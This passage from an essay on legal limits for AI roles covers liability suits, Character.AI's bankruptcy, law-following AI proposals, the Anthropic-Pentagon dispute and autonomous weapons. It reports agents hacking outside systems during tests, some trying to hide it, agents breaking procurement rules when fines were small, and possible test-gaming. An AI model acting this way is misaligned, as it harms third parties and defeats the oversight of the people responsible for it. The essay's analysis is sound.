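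Transcripts can overcome this in individual cases, because they show what the chatbot said when it discouraged a boy from telling his parents. They help less when another person's decision comes between the conversation and the injury. A woman wounded in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the crime (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*), and OpenAI can argue that the gunman made the decision to shoot.

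Winning a lawsuit is of limited use if the company has no money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character Technologies spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company named legal costs as one cause of its bankruptcy, but it would have been in trouble without them. Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026) reports that the two proposed sales of its assets total $44.7 million, which is about what the company was losing every five months. The families' settlements were still preliminary in October, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

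The company had lost much of its value before the sale. Disney hired 66 of its 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to the Swedish news site Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Creditors receive none of that money, which is about four times the price of everything the company is selling. The judge let the sale process go ahead over the states' objections but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees negotiated.

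The buyer of the chatbot platform may not be bound by the promises either. The attorneys general had asked that any buyer remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract contained none of their nine conditions. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder is committed to high safety standards and that accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, but the attorneys general have asked for a week's delay.

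Small losses spread over many people also tend to go uncompensated. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million users $40 each, the total is $40 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $40. American courts can combine such claims in a class action, but they may refuse if every conversation was different. Damages cannot undo a death, and they come late. Setzer died in February 2024, and the settlement came almost two years later, after the company had replaced the models he had used.

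In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech also creates uncertainty. Judge Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech, but a higher court could disagree. Even some lies are protected, as the Supreme Court showed in 2012 when it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. States may still punish fraud, so Pennsylvania's claim about an invented medical licence is fairly strong, unless the court accepts that Emilie was fiction. Duties about the content of advice are more open to challenge, because in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, although it left states room to regulate professional conduct that involves speaking.

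### Flexibility and hidden information

These limits are serious, but several of them apply to statutes as well. A regulator also has trouble showing what a private conversation caused, and a bankrupt company can no more easily pay a fine than pay damages to a family. Liability has an advantage over a list of roles because a court can apply the same five steps when someone is harmed by a chatbot in a role that users have only just invented. The pastor's lawyers, for example, did not need a law about chatbots that mix medicine with religion, a combination that no legislature would have thought to name.

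Liability also depends less on what officials can find out. New York's consumer agency could not tell which employers were using hiring software, but Mobley knew that employers had rejected him and could name the company whose system had processed his applications. Once a case survives the first motions, the claimant can demand internal tests, complaints and chat logs that a provider would never publish. New York's S7263 originally gave users a right to sue. The amended version leaves enforcement to the attorney general, which would reduce speculative claims but lose part of that advantage.

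Providers usually know more than anyone else about how their systems fail, and liability gives them a reason to act on that knowledge before a regulator learns of it. As with New York's bias audits, it can also discourage them from recording what they know. The EU's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence works only if the evidence exists. Liability rules are therefore more useful when combined with a duty to test and keep records, such as the one the AI Act imposes for high-risk systems.

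## Building legal limits into the AI system

The rules described so far apply to people and companies. They work best when somebody decides to put an AI system into a role, such as when an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. An *AI agent*, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, can end up in a role without anyone deciding to put it there.

Suppose a warehouse manager tells an office agent to keep her calendar manageable. Forty people have written to ask for an interview. The agent reads their CVs, offers five of them a slot and sends the rest a polite refusal. It has selected job applicants, a use listed in the AI Act's Annex III, although the provider never marketed it for recruitment and the manager never asked it to choose. A court might still hold the provider or the manager responsible. But a legal duty changes behaviour in advance only if whoever owes it knows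 that it applies, and the manager may not learn what the agent did until weeks later, if at all.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to or would profit from it. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can. Such an agent would be loyal to its user within the law, much like a human employee, who has no duty to obey an unlawful order.

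They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good. A company makes the same calculation when it weighs its gain from a breach against the likely fine. A henchman would also lack some of the weaknesses that get human criminals arrested, since it would not act on impulse or testify against its boss for a shorter sentence.

The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents and require people to design agents that fulfil them. In some settings, it would also require proof of that design before anyone deploys the agent.

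O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law already treats the two as separable, since young children have many rights and few duties. An agent could therefore have duties and no rights. To the objection that an agent is only a tool, they reply that nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would keep their own responsibility, including a duty to make sure that their agents follow the law.

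Many offences also require a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer the equivalent in an AI agent from outward evidence, as they already do with people. An agent could count as knowing whatever information its user gave it, and its written reasoning could be evidence of what it was trying to achieve. Alternatively, legislators could define offences for agents by conduct alone, such as making a false statement to obtain money.

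The case for testing whether an AI system follows the law before it is deployed is strongest where it would be hardest to hold anyone liable afterward. In one scenario from O'Keefe and colleagues, an AI system that runs a prison deceives the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but the AI warden is not a person he can sue, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require an AI agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before it takes a sensitive government post. They are much less certain about requiring this of private companies, and also consider a milder rule that companies disclose which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it follows them.

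### Which law, and whose reading of it

O'Keefe and colleagues would start by having AI agents obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than every statute, and they leave open how far to go beyond that. This is a sensible place to start, but it may leave out most role restrictions. The Illinois therapy law, for example, is a licensing rule with a $10,000 fine, which is far from the central parts of criminal law.

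Unsettled law is harder to build into an AI system. An agent could rely on its own reading, but it might then act on an eccentric conclusion, and thousands of copies might do the same at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of winning by bribing the judge or hiding evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing but note that some rules binding the government almost never reach a court. They would let agents run some legal risk and consult human lawyers in difficult cases. That helps an agent drafting a merger contract more than a chatbot comforting a user at night. To obey the Illinois law, the chatbot would have to recognize when comfort becomes therapy. Legislators, companies and lawyers have not agreed on where that line is, so building the law into the system would leave the model to decide.

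Some laws are unjust. *Law-Following AI* responds that, in a republic, law still has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, including the preferences of the few people who train AI models. Courts can also settle disputes about what the law means, while ethics has no equivalent. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want law to be the only constraint, and they accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. I find this persuasive for countries where voters can replace the legislature. The argument is much weaker where a government uses the law against its critics, because an AI agent that reliably obeys would serve that government more dependably than most officials do.

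Whoever interprets the law for AI agents gains a lot of power. If one trial judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the country, a single mistaken ruling would do far more damage than it does today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over how the law applies to agents first to a panel of judges drawn at random from different districts. Until a court has ruled, though, the company that trains the model will mostly be the one interpreting the law.

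### How companies build limits in today

Developers already use several methods, and each would affect the calendar agent differently.

Training can make the agent less inclined to choose between applicants. In an early version of Anthropic's method, called Constitutional AI, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a written principle. Its choices became training data. *Law-Following AI* quotes one principle, which favoured the answer least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". A version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to these principles, required its models to comply with applicable laws.

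Usage policies bind the customer. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, which is part of its contracts for AI services, requires customers to put strong technical controls on the inputs and outputs of their applications, including those that act autonomously. The warehouse would breach its contract if it had no such controls, but the contract itself doesn't constrain the agent.

Access permissions limit what the agent can do, regardless of its training. If it cannot open the applicants' CVs, it cannot compare them. This makes permissions the most dependable of these methods, but they are imprecise. An agent allowed to read the manager's inbox to arrange meetings can also read every CV attached to a message.

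Monitoring means that a person or a second AI system checks what the agent does. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which introduces a test of whether agents follow procedures, points out that checking the finished output misses steps the agent skipped, such as verifying consent. The manager's calendar would not show that 35 people had received refusals, so a monitor would have to follow the agent's individual steps.

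### Microsoft's draft and Anthropic's constitution

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code ranks above the policies of the business that operates a model, which rank above the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the code's absolute constraints, which include bans on helping with weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance of civilians and manipulation at scale.

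The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Outside that list, the constitution relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules.

Both documents mostly prohibit acts and leave roles such as therapist or recruiter open. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes the closest thing to a role restriction in Microsoft's plans, a test of whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Another test checks whether a model is open about being artificial when a user wants an emotional bond with it. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a persona but does not let Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

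Microsoft's rules on scope are more relevant to an agent that gradually takes on a role it wasn't given. They bar its models from setting their own goals or widening a task beyond what the user or operator has authorised. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) adds that an autonomous task must have an agreed end point, after which the model needs new permission to continue. Under these rules, the calendar agent would have to ask the manager before it turned anyone away. The rules don't need a list of roles, which answers part of the sceptics' case, but someone must still decide what the original task included.

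Microsoft and Anthropic largely agree that their models should accept being stopped. Microsoft's models must not resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. InfoCom describes a test in which a model must stop a file transfer partway through without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down, though it may openly disagree. The companies differ more in their reasons. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* contrasts Anthropic's deep uncertainty about whether Claude could have moral status with Microsoft's flat statement that its AI is not conscious.

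Neither document is law, and either company can rewrite its own. Microsoft has not trained any model on its draft and plans to use a revised version starting in 2027. It also concedes that written objectives alone cannot ensure that a model behaves as intended, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. A published code could still acquire some legal force. If a company advertised that its agents always stop when told to and they did not, a consumer regulator might treat the claim as deceptive, as the Federal Trade Commission did with DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer".

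### How often agents break rules

Researchers have begun to measure whether agents comply with the law. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on three commercial jobs: choosing the main picture for a website, a design for merchandise and an image for a pitch to investors. The agents chose from 200 photographs, half in the public domain and half belonging to a commercial picture library. The researchers matched the two halves so closely that only the information stored with each file revealed its status. Every job could be done lawfully. The table shows how often the agents and 176 human participants picked a protected picture, as a percentage of runs averaged over the three jobs.

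| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout (open-weight) | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Because half the pictures were protected, an agent that chose at random would break the law about half the time. In the first column, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, and the best models did only somewhat better. Humans did about as badly at first, but they almost stopped choosing protected pictures once someone reminded them of the law. The agents also improved a great deal but still chose a protected picture in at least one run in ten.

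In the last column, the commercial models were, oddly, more careful when the user dismissed licences, possibly because the remark raised the subject of copyright. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never looked at the copyright information. In about 25 it had looked, but then assumed that the client had already bought the rights or lost track of which pictures it had ruled out. The agent recognised a legal risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10. Most of these violations look more like carelessness than defiance, and a mandatory licence check before publication would stop many of them.

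In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant and told them about an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

When the instructions said that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule also saved $2,400, so the company would gain on average unless it was certain to be caught. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. The two Google models behaved like O'Keefe's henchman, although nobody had told them to break the law.

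Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These totals make the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because one of the three wordings told them that certification was not mandatory. More worryingly, no model complied in more than 9% of runs when the instructions mentioned the regulation without a direct command, enforcement was weak, and an employee cited an urgent deadline. Adding a standing instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user wanted, restored full compliance in one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, while the other 11 complied in between 0% and 45% of runs.

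Some of the findings are encouraging for regulators. Telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%, so enforcement against companies can also influence their agents if the agents are told about it. Many agents corrected a breach when an employee just asked them to check their answer. In 96% of the 6,743 breaches that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation, and a monitor could look for these mentions.

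Developers can give the agent the text of the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests agents with 600 ordinary requests across six areas of EU law, found that this helps but does not guarantee compliance. Including the text may also carry a risk, because statutes usually contain penalties, and the purchasing experiment suggests that some models treat a small penalty as the price of breaking the law.

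These studies used older or smaller models than the best available in December 2026, so the rates may not describe current products. They do show how hard it would be to prove, before deployment, that an agent follows the law. To be 95% sure that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 tasks, a regulator would need about 3,000 test tasks in a row without a breach. By comparison, Okamoto and colleagues ran each situation 25 times. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests for different rules and pressures, and again after each major update. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents tend to find shortcuts to whatever a test measures, so even an agent with a perfect score might have learned to look lawful to the examiner without treating the law as binding.

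### When tests reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents being tested had acted against real computer systems outside the test. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten test runs. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that in July roughly 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that nobody had asked them to. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

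Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

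That judgement shows how the debate about mental states could apply in practice. A person who breaks into a company's computers in the honest belief that it is an exercise may lack criminal intent, but ignoring mounting signs that the company is real may be reckless, which is enough for some offences. Anthropic based its judgement on the information the models had and what they did with it, much as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a court could. But the judgement has no legal consequence for the models, and any liability would fall on the company that ran the test.

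### Duties to test and contain

A sceptic can read these incidents as proof that legal duties on companies do not control what agents do. The developers' agents broke into computers even though this was already a crime and the developers had money, expert staff and strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment.

The defenders argue that the law prohibited the harm but required few precautions against it. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. In the United States, where these developers are based, state laws mainly require them to publish safety frameworks. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how well a binding duty to contain tests would work, because hardly any developer was under one.

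I think the defenders have the stronger argument, at least for testing. A legislature can require a developer to have someone outside the test team confirm that the test environment has no route to the internet, to give the agent only the access it needs, and to keep a way of stopping the agent that it cannot reach. Legislation can't ensure that a model correctly judges whether its surroundings are real, but in Anthropic's four cases, a working check of the connection would very probably have kept the models away from outside systems, whatever they believed. An inspector can also verify such a check far more easily than a model's respect for the law.

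Containment helps less once an agent is in use, because a purchasing agent has to contact suppliers and a calendar agent has to read email. For these agents, the law could require narrow permissions, a record of each step, and human approval before they take on a new kind of task. These requirements depend on a company controlling the system, so they are easiest to enforce for hosted services and hardest for open-weight models.

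A law that requires developers to test agents but not to contain them could make matters worse, since these agents reached real systems during tests of their abilities. A developer that must disclose every escape also has a reason to run fewer difficult tests, much as New York employers had a reason not to publish a bad audit. Legislators would therefore have to require a minimum amount of testing as well as reports of the results.

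## Restricting the state's own use, from ministries to weapons

A government can inspect a company that breaks a rule about AI, fine it and order it to stop, but an army or ministry that breaks one belongs to the same state as its enforcer, and sometimes wrote the rule itself. In one small example, the New Orleans police dismissed complaints about their own use of facial recognition.

Legislators often exempt the most sensitive uses from AI laws. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Face recognition software therefore falls under the Act when border guards use it to check travellers, but not when an army uses it to find enemy officers. The Act is also more lenient with the public bodies it does cover. Each member state decides how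 far regulators may fine its own authorities, and high-risk police and migration systems go into a part of the EU's register that the public cannot read.

Secrecy makes breaches hard to find. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses this problem under the name that the law professor Ashley Deeks gave it. The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its users may not be able to follow. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI may weaken two informal checks, leaks and friction between agencies. If software lets five people do the work of 200 analysts in a surveillance programme, only five people remain who might object or talk to a reporter.

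### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit the American military's use of its AI by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted those terms and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

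That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It objected to mass surveillance because, in its view, the law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully buy commercial data and read public posts, for example, and AI could combine them into a profile of every resident, which no team of analysts could do.

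On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement statutes. The day after he signed, his negotiator emailed Anthropic a new draft and said the two sides were "very close".

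Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute at issue in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it.

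In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation in that sense, even when the supplier means well. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports her view that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it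 do. The same article warns that on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that the two limits existed only in writing, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, enforce the limits technically, or change a model after delivering it. The government eventually dropped its claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority in Washington considered the next model, which Anthropic might train to refuse what its contract prohibited. Claude had already refused some government requests. In one case that the government cited in California, staff at the Centers for Disease Control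 and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The department also tests each new model before using it, which should catch many refusals, though probably not one that appears only in an unforeseen battle.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) wrote that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The appeals ruling does not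 bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

### Contract terms in place of a statute

The government has a serious argument that it, rather than a vendor, should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. A Pentagon official told the California court that Anthropic had said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. Voters also can't replace Anthropic's chief executive, as they can a president or a Congress. Someone who likes these two limits might dislike the next supplier's, such as a refusal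 to support an ally the supplier disapproves of.

But this is an argument for having elected officials set the limits, and they had set few. An "all lawful uses" term restrains the military only as far as the law does, so it does not fix any gaps in the law. If Congress had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with AI, Anthropic's term on it would have been redundant. The Pentagon also did not need a designation to avoid Anthropic's terms. Lin accepted that it was free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns.

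The main weakness of using a contract to restrict a role is that it covers one supplier's product and leaves the role open to everyone else's, much as Ash's departure from Illinois left ChatGPT available there. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. A contractual limit is also hard to police, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and would have had to learn of a breach from someone else.

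Anthropic kept its voluntary promise and lost the customer, at a cost that it puts in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. This differs from the usual argument for binding law, which is that companies drop voluntary promises when they become expensive. If the appeals ruling survives, future suppliers will have more reason not to ask for terms like Anthropic's. Henderson warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

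### Human judgement over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets rules for autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) contrasts this with semi-autonomous weapons, such as a homing missile that pursues a target an operator has picked. The Pentagon requires designers of both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions.

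The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version of the directive clarifies what "appropriate" means. Suppose an officer launches a drone that circles over a valley for two hours and attacks whatever its software classifies as an armoured vehicle. The department could call that an appropriate level of judgement because the officer chose the valley and the time, and engineers tested the drone. It could say the same of a drone that targets people carrying rifles.

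The standard is vague so that it can cover very different weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than anyone can approve each shot, whereas a planned strike on a building leaves hours for a person to decide. A fixed requirement that suited the strike would make the gun useless. But the regulator that interprets the standard also buys and uses the weapons, and it can rewrite the text. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also notes that the directive never covered the CIA, the police or border control.

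The coalition Stop Killer Robots proposes a stricter rule, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This would clearly prohibit the drone that looks for people with rifles. The drone that looks for armoured vehicles is harder to classify, partly because vehicles have crews and partly because "meaningfully" is no more exact than "appropriate". The proposal is strict only where it names a kind of target, and the rest of it is a standard too. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

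American practice may be moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, because the Pentagon has not published the doctrine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also planning a new command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

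### The United Nations decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but that the United States and Russia did not. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

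The government experts who write the instrument will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding document, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, since 163 states had called for negotiations a month before.

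That majority cannot adopt a protocol by itself, because the convention's members decide by consensus and a single government can block one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states that used this rule to prevent progress. Willing states could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might then stay out. In the meantime, under existing law, an army must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

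### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

A protocol to the same convention is the best evidence that states will give up a weapon in advance, which sceptics sometimes deny. In October 1995 governments prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and agreed not to transfer them. The technology was close to use. The US military had been developing portable lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for export. The Pentagon cancelled its main programme that autumn. In the three decades since, no evidence has emerged of any army routinely blinding soldiers with lasers.

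The ban on blinding lasers was unusually easy for armies to accept. A force that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him, so it lost little by giving the weapon up. Armies also kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, even though these can blind someone by accident, because the protocol bans only lasers designed to blind. A breach would also leave evidence, since field hospital staff would notice dozens of soldiers with burned retinas.

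Autonomous weapons differ on each point. A drone that picks its own target has a large advantage because it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and armies have already begun to test and deploy such systems. A software update can make a legal drone illegal by removing the step at which a person approves the strike. The wreckage and injuries don't show whether anyone approved it, so inspectors would need the weapon's records, which belong to the army under suspicion.

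The laser protocol therefore shows that an advance ban can hold, but it is weak evidence that states would obey a ban that made them lose battles. It also suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people would have a better chance than a ban on autonomy in general. The narrower ban would be closer to the 1995 model because armies could keep their missile defences.

### Who may launch nuclear weapons

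Ordering the use of a nuclear weapon is among the easiest roles to describe, and few people want AI to fill it. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement between their two countries, though the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The statement with China is a political statement, not a treaty. It doesn't define control, and neither side can inspect the other's command system.

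American law goes only slightly further. A defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it attaches no penalty. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have had more force by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it as a separate law. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear powers appear to have no binding agreement with each other on the subject.

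Both governments have an interest in keeping this promise, since neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. It is harder to ensure that the person deciding has enough information to judge whether an attack is real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. A leader who has six minutes to respond to a single high-confidence warning from an AI system is formally in control but has much less to reason with than Petrov did. A ban on automated launch would not cover that system, because it only advises. An effective rule would also have to require a second source of warning that doesn't depend on the same software.

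### Albania's AI minister

In civil government, a title can make AI look more powerful than it is. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as the world's first AI minister and said it would make public procurement free of corruption. Until then, Diella had helped citizens obtain documents on a government website. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, which excludes software.

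The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, rather than appointing it to an ordinary ministerial post. Legal responsibility therefore stayed with a human politician, and a law forbidding AI to hold ministerial office would have changed very little in Albania beyond how Diella was announced.

A restriction has to depend on what a system decides in practice, whatever its title. If an official signs whatever ranking of bids the software produces, the software decides who builds the road, even if it is only called a "procurement assistant". A system with the title of minister may decide nothing if officials evaluate the bids themselves. To tell which is happening, an auditor would need to know who can change the ranking, how often anyone does, and whether a losing bidder can get the reasons. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach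 to credit scores when it looked at whether banks followed them in practice.

### Asking the legislature first

Governments may give AI real power without announcing it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that the US executive be required to get permission from Congress before giving AI such power. O'Keefe starts from the soldiers and civil servants whom AI might replace. They can refuse an unlawful order, and they have reason to, since they may be prosecuted for obeying it. The threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system built to obey. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments, and if a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design will matter at least as much as who runs the department.

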